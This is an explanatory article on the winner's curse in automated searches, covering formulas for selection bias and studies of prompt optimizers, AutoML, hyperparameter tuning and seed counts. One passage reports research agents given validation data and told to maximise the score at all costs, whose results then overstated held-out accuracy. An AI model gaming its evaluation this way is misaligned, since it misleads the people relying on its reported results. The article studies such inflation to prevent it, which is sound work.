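# How to re-estimate the winner of an automated search: fresh seeds, held-back tests and multiple-comparison corrections

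## Why does the best score in a search overstate the winner's quality?

In machine learning, an automated search is a program that tries many versions of something, such as a prompt for a language model, a training recipe, a computer program or the design of an AI agent, and keeps the version with the best score. The system being improved often writes the new versions itself. On average, the best score overstates the winner's quality, because a version can come top by being good or by being lucky, and the winner of a large field has usually been both. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most. It happens even without cheating, bugs or a badly made test. The remedies all start with measuring the winner again on evidence that played no part in choosing it.

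### The search loop

A plain search repeats four steps.

1. Propose. A program or a language model writes a candidate, meaning anything the search proposes and scores.
2. Run. For a training recipe this means training a model. For a prompt it means letting a fixed model answer questions under that prompt. Most runs involve random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them, so a new seed gives a new draw of the result.
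3. Score. The search marks the output on a selection set, the test items whose scores decide which candidates stay.
4. Keep the best. A candidate that beats the best score so far takes its place, and the loop starts again until the budget runs out.

These steps don't require a held-back test, which is a set of items used neither in the search nor in choosing the winner. *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a search that lacked one. Zhang and Zhao had written a small search program that picks models for tabular data. It scored every candidate on the test split and reported the highest score. Their headline number was therefore the maximum of dozens of noisy estimates, while each rival system had been scored on the same test once. Their code included a module for splitting off a validation set, but the search never called it.

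### Why the maximum is biased when no single score is

Each measured score is a candidate's true quality plus noise. True quality is the average score the candidate would get over endless new seeds and new items. The noise averages zero, so the average of repeated scores for one candidate would approach its true quality. This is what "unbiased" means, and it holds for a candidate chosen before scoring. It doesn't hold for the winner of a search, because the search uses the scores to choose it.

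*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) made this point about business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. One of its examples, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), has two options with the same true value. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say one point. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, and the chosen option then looks a point better than it is. In the fourth case, both estimates are too low, and the chosen option looks a point worse than it is. The winner's error therefore averages half a point upwards, although each option's own error averages zero.

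The general proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors. Let W be the candidate with the highest measured score and B the candidate with the highest true quality. W's measured score is at least as high as B's, and its true quality is no higher, so W's error (measured minus true) is at least as large as B's. The measurements don't affect which candidate is B, so B's error averages zero and W's error averages at least zero. W's average error is strictly positive if any other candidate has a chance of outscoring B.

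The idea appears in several fields. A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), traces that name to Smith and Winkler. In machine learning, the standard reference is *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010), which showed that tuning a model's settings on a finite sample fits them to that sample's random quirks, just as training does.

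### A formula for the size of the bias

Suppose the true qualities of the K candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the noise is normal with standard deviation e. Measured scores then have standard deviation σ, where σ² = s² + e². The share of score variance that comes from true quality is h = s²/σ².

The highest of K measured scores lies, on average, σ × κ above the mean of the field. Here κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution: about 1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16 and 2.51 for K = 100. Of any candidate's measured lead over the field, a share h is real on average and the rest is luck. This is ordinary regression to the mean. Multiplying the two gives

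**expected overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ**

where the overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on fresh evidence. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive this result for loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. They point out that the real part of the lead, h × σ × κ, is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' superiority will reach the offspring.

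The table fixes the noise at 1 point and varies the other two quantities. Each cell gives how much the winner's score overstates its quality, then the winner's true lead over the average candidate, both in points.

| Spread of true quality | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (h = 0) | 1.03 / 0 | 1.77 / 0 | 2.51 / 0 |
| 1 point (h = 0.5) | 0.73 / 0.73 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.77 / 1.77 |
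| 3 points (h = 0.9) | 0.33 / 2.93 | 0.56 / 5.03 | 0.79 / 7.14 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 4 candidates to 16 adds about as much as going from 16 to 100, and κ is only about 3.24 for a thousand candidates. The common approximation √(2 ln K) is too high at these sizes, giving 1.67 for four candidates. The spread of true quality matters more. When candidates differ greatly, the winner is mostly chosen for its quality, but when they are nearly equal, it is mostly chosen by luck. Candidates are likely to be nearly equal late in a search, when they are small variations on something that already works.

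Only noise that differs between candidates belongs in the formula. If the selection set is easy, every score rises together and the ranking doesn't change. In Smith and Winkler's two-option example, perfectly correlated errors remove the bias. Zhang and Zhao make the same observation about candidates scored on shared test rows, and warn that the ordinary standard error of one model's accuracy is therefore too large to use in the formula. The share of noise that candidates have in common varies from case to case. In Hu and Tang's runs, the part specific to each candidate made up 44 to 60% of the noise variance in a comparison with the current best.

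The formula also describes the top-scoring candidate before the loop decides whether to adopt it. Most loops adopt a change only if it beats the current best, and that filter adds its own bias, even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang consider one harmful change whose true effect is −e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. The measurement is correct on average, but the change passes the filter only when the noise exceeds e. This happens about one time in six, and in those cases the measured gain overstates the true effect by 1.53e on average. All this assumes a selection set that no earlier decision has used. When a loop reuses its items for many rounds, the current best was chosen partly through luck on those same items, which biases every new comparison, and the simple formula no longer applies.

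### Two sources of noise, and one hundred equal candidates

Seed noise is variation in a score that comes from the run's random choices. Item noise is variation that comes from which test items were drawn. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them with the law of total variance, which splits the total variance of a model's score into the variance due to the questions and the average variance due to re-answering the same question. To illustrate item noise, Wang describes two models answering 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right, the other gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Repeated runs on the same questions would never reveal item noise, because the scores would always be 50 and 52. But another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, since the number correct has a standard deviation of about five.

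Item noise can be very large when the selection set is small. The per-item variances that Hu and Tang report for prompt rewrites give a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 points when a rewrite is compared with its predecessor on 16 items, and 1 to 3 points on 256 items.

Suppose a search covers 100 training recipes that are all equally good, though nobody knows this. The search trains one model per recipe and scores each model on the same selection set. Seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and item noise 0.8, counting only the part that differs between candidates. The variances add to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00, so the total noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Since the candidates do not differ in true quality, h is zero, and the winner's score overstates its recipe's quality by 2.5 points.

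The seed contributed 36% of that luck, or 0.9 points, and the items contributed 64%, or 1.6 points, in proportion to their variances. A second measurement removes the luck that came from whichever of these it draws again.

| Second measurement | Average excess that remains |
|---|---|
| New seeds, same items | 1.6 points |
| Same trained model, new items | 0.9 points |
| New seeds and new items | none |

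Retraining the winning recipe with new seeds and scoring it on the old items removes the luck of the training run, but not the luck of having items that suit the recipe. A researcher who reruns the winner ten times this way will get ten similar scores that average about 1.6 points too high, and may well take their agreement for confirmation. Scoring the original trained model on new items removes the luck of the items and leaves 0.9 points from the training run. Those 0.9 points are a real advantage of that particular model over a typical model trained from the recipe, so anyone who deploys it gets the benefit, but anyone who retrains from the recipe does not.

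### The trained model, the recipe and the search procedure

The size of the winner's curse therefore depends on what the score is supposed to describe. If it describes the trained model, which is one fixed set of weights, new test items are enough to re-estimate it. Estimating the quality of the recipe, which is the data, architecture, settings and everything else except the seed, requires new seeds as well as new test items.

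The claim may also be about the search procedure, that this way of searching tends to find good recipes. Re-measuring one winner, however carefully, gives only a single observation of that tendency. Cawley and Talbot argue that evaluators should treat the learning algorithm and the selection method as one unit, and should repeat the whole selection on each new sample of data. In the example, a researcher who did this would run the search several times with new selection sets and score each winning recipe on new seeds and held-back items. The results would correctly show that the winners are, on average, only as good as a recipe picked at random from the hundred, because there was no better recipe for the search to find.

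The lucky model in the example has a 0.9-point advantage, but for ordinary image classifiers the real advantage may be close to zero. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds passed 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Across runs, accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but Jordan estimates that accuracy on the underlying population of images had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, which is about one twentieth of the variance seen on the test set.

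The rest is an interaction between seed and items, where a given network happens to get these particular images right. Either new seeds or new items will remove it. If the seed noise in the example split as it did in Jordan's experiment, the winning model's real advantage would shrink from 0.9 points to less than 0.05.

The result does not hold for every kind of training. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large on a small paraphrase task, training was unstable and true quality varied between seeds by about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller BERT-Base. Image classifiers also varied more between seeds on images unlike their training data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) applied Jordan's split to a different score, the share of test images for which software can prove that no small disturbance changes the network's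 answer. On handwritten digits, the correlation between networks' scores on the two halves of the images was at least 96.6%. On photographs of frost on Mars, it fell as low as 31.1%. These figures are rough, because there were only ten networks per dataset and 50 images in each half, but the gap between them is large.

Le and Cao object to picking the luckiest seed at all, because doing so makes the seed another setting to tune. Their objection seems right for claims about a training method. But if a team will deploy one particular network, a lead that holds up on new test items is worth having, whatever produced it.

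In some searches, a lucky seed produces nothing that can be deployed. If the candidate is a prompt for a fixed model, the seed only affects which answers the model samples, and the model will sample new answers for the next batch of questions. Image generators have randomness in both training and sampling. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compares the two on a common measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, and reports that retraining the same recipe moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a fixed model. Redrawing the images many times would therefore have given a precise score for that one model but revealed almost nothing about the recipe.

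### An inflated estimate is not the same as a wrong winner

In the hundred-candidate example, all the recipes were equally good, so the search could not pick a wrong one. The only error was the winner's score, which was too high. When candidates differ in quality, noise can also give a worse candidate the best score.

A search can usually pick the best option and still substantially overstate its value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options whose true values are equally spaced and whose estimates have a standard deviation of one. These results replace figures in the original article that understated the bias. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. When they are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the average overstatement is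 still 0.54. When they are two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, and the average overstatement is 0.21.

The normal model lets us measure both faults in points. With 100 candidates again, one point of noise and one point of spread in true quality, the winner's measured lead over the pool mean averages about 3.5 points, of which 1.8 are real. The best candidate in the pool has a true lead of 2.5 on average. A confirmation stage, meaning an evaluation on fresh seeds and items after the search has stopped, would lower the estimate from 3.5 to 1.8, but it would not recover the 0.7 points lost by keeping the wrong candidate. To recover any of that, the researcher would also have to re-measure the runners-up and be willing to switch.

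Sometimes the loss from a wrong choice is much larger. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on thirteen benchmarks. The simple version used one scale setting for all input features, and the flexible version used a separate setting for each. With the best settings, the flexible version would do at least as well, because it could reproduce the simple one exactly. On a heart-disease dataset, it reached a better value of the selection criterion, 37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better. But its error rate on separate test data was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. A fresh test would have revealed the bad choice, but only a less noisy selection criterion could have made it less likely. Cawley and Talbot therefore consider low variance in the criterion at least as important as lack of bias when the purpose is to choose. The most direct way to reduce the variance is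 to use a larger selection set, which takes evaluations that could have gone to trying more candidates or confirming the winner.

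## How large is the overstatement in practice?

Measured overstatements range from about a quarter of a point to more than 25 points. The largest come from searches that choose among prompts using 16 test items, and the smallest from searches that score every candidate on thousands of items.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang studied loops in which a small language model improves its own instruction. Each loop starts from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model reads its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores the new versions on the selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. The three tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school maths problems). For each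 task, Hu and Tang set aside 600 items that played no part in the search and used them to measure real accuracy.

In their first, exploratory runs, they showed the model mistakes from the selection set itself, so a larger set gave the model more to learn from as well as a more precise score. For the main study, they drew the mistakes from a separate pool of 256 items, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run, and ran eight seeds for every combination of model, task and selection-set size.

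Each cell below gives the gain in held-out accuracy, then how far the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy, both in points.

| Model and task | 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 13.7 / 17.3 | 18.5 / 8.0 | 24.2 / 1.4 |
| 7B model, TREC | 14.0 / 16.6 | 19.8 / 5.4 | 20.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | −0.6 / 13.2 | 0.0 / 5.3 | −0.5 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 1.5 / 19.6 | −1.1 / 12.2 | 3.1 / 4.9 |

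The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. This decrease was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops raised their selection scores by 12.5 points on average, while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The formula in the previous section gives a rough check on these numbers. Using 16 times as many items divides the noise by four, so the bias should fall by a factor of 4 if the candidates are equally good and by a factor of 16 if true differences dominate the noise. The measured factors fall within this range, from 4 on GSM8K to about 13 on TREC with the 7B model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula strictly applies only to a selection set that no earlier decision has used.

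A closer test uses only the changes that loops adopted in the first round, when the selection set was still fresh. Hu and Tang predicted the overstatement of these changes from a separate pilot study and the noise in each round. With 16 items, the overstatement averaged 9.1 points, and the prediction was 9.0. With 64 items, it averaged 3.2 points, and the prediction was 3.8. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points, and the prediction was 7.0.

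The overstatement was smaller for later changes, averaging 5.2 points with 16 items. This is probably because luck has already inflated the current instruction's score on these items, and a new instruction has to beat that inflated score. But the overstatements add up as the loop adopts more changes. With 16 items, the accumulated overstatement averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 over the last ten.

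### Two prompt optimizers and a question of definition

Hu and Tang then tested two existing programs that search for better prompts. GEPA uses a language model to analyze failures and rewrite the prompt, and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed set of instructions and then searches among them. Both programs improved prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, a current small model, with five seeds per condition. In the "strong start" rows, GEPA began from a prompt it had already optimized.

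Each cell gives the gain measured on the validation items, then the real gain on the 600 held-out items.

| Search and task | 16 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| GEPA, strong start, TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start, Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
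| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

These figures are for the validation scores that the programs use to choose among candidates. They aren't evidence against GEPA's published gains, which its developers measured on separate test sets.

With only 16 validation items, the winning prompt's score and the starting prompt's score can both be wrong, and both errors affect the measured gain. On TREC, the gain was overstated by 19.6 points because the winner's validation score was 14.1 points too high and the starting prompt happened to score 5.5 points too low. On Banking77, the winner's score was 24.6 points too high, but the starting prompt's score was also 7 points too high, so the gain was overstated by only 17.6 points.

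The GEPA comparison also changes both the size of the validation set and the number of candidates tried. Each candidate uses 16 or 256 evaluations, so under an equal budget the smaller set lets GEPA try far more candidates. When Hu and Tang extended the runs to 2,250 evaluations, GEPA had collected 91 prompts with 16 items and 9 with 256. On TREC, the measured gain was then 26.5 points too high with 16 items and 1.9 points too low with 256. Even so, the real gains were almost the same, at 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256.

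MIPROv2 gives a cleaner comparison because it drew nearly identical instructions in both conditions. The larger set improved its choice, doubling the real gain on TREC. With 16 items, each answer is worth 6.25 points, so ties are common. In three runs, between six and nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

The measured overstatement is smaller with larger validation pools, but it also depends on what the researcher compares the winner with. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The best score exceeded their reference value by 3.1 points on maths and 1.9 on law after random search, and by 1.4 and 1.0 after a search with the DSPy toolkit. But the reference value is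 for a rule that spreads its choice over the whole shortlist, and with their settings a prompt that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, so some of the winner's lead over it reflects a better prompt.

Another of their baselines comes closer to measuring the overstatement. It picks the best prompt on half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten random splits. The ordinary best score exceeds this baseline by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method. This gap is slightly larger than the true overstatement, because picking on half the items gives a slightly worse prompt than picking on all of them.

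### An AutoML system that chose on its test data

An AutoML system picks and tunes a model for a table of data without human help. Zhang and Zhao compared their system, Orcetra, with two established ones, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, with ties on the rest. A sign test comparing Orcetra with FLAML gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵.

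Most of the lead was an artefact. As the previous section described, Orcetra chose its models by their scores on the test data. It also overran its time limit, because it checked the clock before starting each candidate but never interrupted one that was running. It used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The tiny p-value did not rule out bias, since a sign test measures only how consistent the wins are, and a bias that favours the same system on every dataset also produces consistent wins.

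Zhang and Zhao then corrected both faults and re-ran the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra now chose its model on a validation split taken from the training data, an outside process enforced the deadline with a grace period, and every system got an equal share of the processor. On these datasets, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. FLAML won 28.0% and AutoGluon 27.3%, and neither head-to-head difference was significant.

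Two separate runs can't show how much each fault contributed, because everything changed at once. To isolate the choice of model, Zhang and Zhao recorded both selection rules inside the same run. The search trained each candidate once and scored it twice, on the validation split and on the test split, but only the validation score guided the search. Afterwards they could calculate three results from one set of candidates:

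- the highest test score of any candidate, which is what the old rule would have reported;
- the test score of the candidate that the validation split chose;
- the test score of that same candidate after retraining on all the training data, which is the fair comparison with the other systems.

On the 104 datasets with all three results, Orcetra's win rate was 37.5% under the old rule and 32.7% under the new one. Choosing on the test data had therefore inflated the win rate by 4.8 percentage points, or five datasets. Retraining on all the data then raised the win rate to 40.4%, a gain of 7.7 points, which is larger than the effect of choosing on the test data.

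Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining fall to unequal computing time. In the original run, four jobs competed for the same processor, so FLAML and AutoGluon tried fewer models, while Orcetra took longer. Zhang and Zhao inferred this cause by elimination, since no run changed the time limit alone, but FLAML's rise from 11.2% to 28.0% supports it.

This account doesn't fit one earlier Orcetra result well. In a 30-second comparison with FLAML alone, run one dataset at a time, Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets, although the two systems used almost the same median time. Peeking was worth 4.8 points in the corrected run (five datasets in 104), which is too little to explain that margin. It may have been worth more in the original runs, because the search evaluated more candidates. A related 30-second experiment had a median of 48 search steps per dataset, against 16 candidates in the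 corrected run. So 4.8 points is a clean measurement of the corrected run, but probably a low estimate for the original one.

Computing time also caused a third error, which Zhang and Zhao found while writing the paper. In a later re-run on the regression datasets, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91 of 131 because the machine was busier and the two rival systems scored worse. The gain had seemed to come from a new feature, but the search never selected that feature.

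### Why the bias was a fifth of the usual bound

In the same recordings, the old rule inflated Orcetra's accuracy by an average of 0.27 points across 79 classification datasets. This is the difference between the highest test score and the test score of the candidate chosen on the validation split. The usual bound, noise times √(2 ln K), gave 1.30 points.

Zhang and Zhao used the standard error of a single model's accuracy as their measure of noise, which is about 0.56 points for a typical test set of 6,000 rows. Their main explanation for the gap is that this figure includes noise shared by all the candidates, which doesn't affect their ranking. For example, if two models are both right or both wrong on each of 98 items out of 100, luck on those items shifts both scores equally, and the remaining two items can separate the scores by at most two points.

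Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, had made this argument for image classifiers. They compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on an image. On average this happened for 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models' mistakes were independent. Models from an automated architecture search on a smaller dataset agreed more often, on 97.5% of images, but their accuracies were near 97%, so even independent models would agree on about 94%.

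If two equally accurate models agree on a share a of the items, the noise specific to each has a variance of (1 − a)/2 per item, while the full noise of a model with accuracy p has a variance of p(1 − p). With 75% accuracy and 85% agreement, these variances are 0.075 and 0.188, so the noise that can favour one candidate has a standard deviation 63% as large as that of the full noise. This reduction is useful but much smaller than a factor of five. For shared noise to explain the whole gap, Orcetra's candidates would have had to agree on about 98% of rows, which seems unlikely for a pool that mixed decision trees with linear models and nearest-neighbour methods.

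Two other things probably contributed. The bound assumed 40 candidates, but the corrected search tried a median of 16. The bound also compared the winner with the average of equally good candidates, whereas real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the bias. Zhang and Zhao acknowledge both points. The table adds the corrections one at a time for a test set of 6,000 rows. The 85% agreement figure comes from ImageNet, and the spread in the last row was chosen to bring the result down to the measured value.

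| Assumptions | Expected bias |
|---|---|
| 40 equal candidates, independent noise, √(2 ln K) | 1.5 points |
| 16 candidates, exact expected maximum | 1.0 |
| Candidates also agree on 85% of rows | 0.6 |
| True quality also varies by 0.75 points | 0.27 |

So ordinary values would explain the measurement. The bound is still useful as a quick screen because it uses two numbers that are easy to log. A lead larger than the bound is unlikely to be selection bias, while a smaller one needs a proper test.

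The average bias of 0.27 points was larger than Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on classification tasks in the original comparison, which was 0.10 points. The bias varied widely between datasets. It was zero on two thirds of them, because the same model scored best on both the validation and test splits, and 3.25 points on the worst. The average bias grew with the length of the search, from 0.11 points after two candidates to 0.27 after 80, although few searches lasted that long.

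### How often does a search end with something worse than it had?

Besides overstating its winner, a search can discard a better candidate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) studies this for hyperparameters, the settings of a training program that it doesn't learn from data. The paper defines overtuning as the test error of the final configuration minus the lowest test error of any configuration that led at some point in the search. Overtuning requires an overstated score, but an overstated score doesn't always cause overtuning. If every leader's score is too high by the same amount, the search still ends with the best of them.

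To compare different tasks, they divide overtuning by the largest improvement over the first configuration that the search had in hand. A value of 0.1 means that the search gave back a tenth of its progress, and a value above 1 means that it ended with something worse than its first attempt. They calculated this for published data from seven earlier studies:

- about 60% of searches showed no overtuning;
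- about 70% gave back less than a tenth of their progress;
- about 10% ended worse than they began.

One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches that had almost no test improvement to lose. Excluding them is reasonable because dividing by a number near zero gives meaningless results, but it could hide some of the failures. The excluded searches include those where switching away from the first configuration was a loss because no later leader ever beat it on test data.

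Schneider and colleagues also looked for causes in 14,400 searches of 500 configurations each. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, cut the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. Flexible models overtuned much more often. The odds for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, were about five times those for a simple linear model. Longer searches also overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off.

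The same remedies reduced the inflation of the winner's score. For the linear model, judged by accuracy on a single split of 500 observations, the fitted gap between validation and test error was 3.0 points. Using 5,000 observations lowered the gap by 2.6 points on average, and repeated cross-validation lowered it by 2.8.

But a search can choose a better configuration even when its scores are more biased. Some searches draw a new random split for every configuration, which makes item noise specific to each candidate and so should increase the winner's curse. In searches that evaluated each configuration on a single split and scored models by how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones, redrawing the split widened the gap between validation and test scores by 5.5 points. Yet the final configurations scored about 0.6 points better on test data. This may be because a search with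 a fixed split keeps favouring configurations that happen to suit that split. Across all the experimental conditions together, however, redrawing slightly increased overtuning.

### When the bias is large and when it is negligible

The measurements above fit a simple calculation. Suppose a search compares 16 candidates on the same items, and for any two candidates, exactly one is right on a fixed share of those items. The formula from the previous section then gives these overstatements, in points.

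| Candidates | 16 items | 256 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality, disagree on 20% | 14 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Equal quality, disagree on 2% | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| True quality varies by 3 points, disagree on 20% | 13 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The number of items matters most. The bias is large when there are few items and many candidates that give dissimilar answers. Differences in the candidates' true quality reduce the bias, but only once the noise is small enough for the search to detect them. With 16 items, a true spread of 3 points hardly helps. GEPA's strong starts were the worst combination, because the easy improvements had already been made and about a hundred prompts were compared on just 16 items.

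The table leaves out seed noise, and more test items can average away only part of it. Careless evaluation adds more noise. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that enter data-science competitions. Earlier work had found that choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference is the winner's curse, since the same test scores chose the entry and earned the medal.

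Earlier researchers had blamed the rest on agents overfitting their validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead blamed noisy evaluation, including bugs that inflated scores and random data splits that let weak solutions survive because of a lucky seed. They used the same splits for all candidates, hid the labels from the agents and kept separate data for the final choice. With these changes, the average percentile rank kept improving, from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72.

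The bias is negligible when a search scores a modest number of similar candidates on thousands of items. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude-based research agents eight machine-learning tasks, most of them with at least 5,000 validation examples. After each agent finished, a second model compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then rebuilt the first agent's model from that prompt and the training data, without seeing any validation results. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. If the gains had come from quirks of the validation set, a prompt that short could hardly have carried them.

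A large validation set gives this protection only while the search receives nothing but scores. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

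## What does re-running the winner with new seeds show, and how many seeds are enough?

Re-running the winner with new seeds shows how much of its score came from a lucky run. It is often the easiest check, because it needs no new test data. A researcher needs about 16 new runs each of the winner and a baseline to detect a difference of one standard deviation of the seed noise, and about 63 of each to detect half that difference. Many published comparisons use three runs, or only one.

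### The procedure

1. Freeze the finalists. Save the code, settings and prompts of the winner and of any runners-up worth checking, and stop changing them.
2. Draw seeds that the search never used. Fix the list, including its length, before the first run.
3. Run every finalist and the baseline on the same new seeds.
4. Report every run.
5. Quote the mean of the new runs alone.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent with most of these steps built in. The agent runs an unchanged baseline on several seeds to measure the noise. After the search, it groups the runs that differ only in their seed, ranks the configurations and re-runs the top few on new seeds. It credits an improvement only if the gain exceeds the noise by a set margin and the configuration meets its constraints on every seed. Without the grouping, a configuration run on five seeds would enter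 the ranking as five candidates, and its luckiest run would determine its rank.

The baseline needs new runs as much as the winner does, because selection may have inflated the baseline's search score or bad luck may have lowered it.

Including the search runs in the average brings back part of the bias. If the search scored the winner on m seeds and the researcher adds n new ones, the combined mean keeps m/(m + n) of the original seed luck, or 23% with three old seeds and ten new ones. In the hundred-candidate example, where the winner's run carried 0.9 points of seed luck, averaging it with four new runs leaves 0.18 points. A plain average doesn't correct for the selection, though some estimators that use both stages do.

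Dropping poor runs has the same effect, because it also selects by score. Leaving out the worst of five runs raises the mean by 0.29 seed standard deviations on average, and leaving out the worst of ten raises it by 0.17. Adding seeds until the mean looks good, or repeating the whole confirmation until it succeeds, also selects for lucky results.

If a machine crashes for reasons unrelated to the recipe, the researcher can safely rerun the same seed, but if training diverges, the failure counts as a result, since anyone who uses the recipe will see it about as often. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, retried 50 interrupted jobs with identical inputs and did not recompute any saved results.

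### How many seeds

Suppose both arms of a comparison have the same seed noise, with standard deviation sd, and their true means differ by d. With n runs per arm, the difference between the two measured means has a standard error of sd × √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

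**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sd/d)²**

| True difference | Seeds per arm |
|---|---|
| 2 seed standard deviations | 4 |
| 1 seed standard deviation | 16 |
| Half of one | 63 |
| A quarter of one | 251 |

The formula assumes the noise is known. If the noise has to be estimated from the same runs, a t-test needs slightly more seeds per arm, 6 instead of 4 in the top row and 17 instead of 16 in the next. With three seeds per arm, the true difference has to be about three standard deviations for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

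Three seeds can be enough when the effect is large. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) compares methods that let an AI agent improve its own harness, meaning the instructions, tools and control code around a fixed language model. On held-out office tasks, the unmodified agent averaged 38.0% and the paper's method, RuHarness, averaged 50.0%. Both had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over three seeds, so the gain was six standard deviations. But the next-best method averaged 47.3% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so RuHarness led it by only about one standard deviation. If that is the true difference, confirming it would take about 15 seeds per method.

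The formula requires an estimate of the noise, which researchers usually get by repeating the baseline. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each of eight baseline settings three times. On one set of 87 tasks, the success rate had a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4.1 points. With that much noise, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 10 or 11 points about one time in twenty. Running every combination in the study three times would have cost about $7,500, so the researchers repeated only the baselines and nine other settings.

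A standard deviation from three runs is very rough. If the noise is normal, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Pooling the variances of several similar settings helps.

Each repeat also has to re-run the whole process, not just the scoring. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make programs run faster, scoring the same submissions again gave a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, while independent runs of the agents varied by 2.5 to 4.4 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar gap for fine-tuned language models, where changing only the training seed moved results about twice as much as the sampling error that papers usually quote. Using the smaller figure in the formula would underestimate the required number of seeds by a factor of several.

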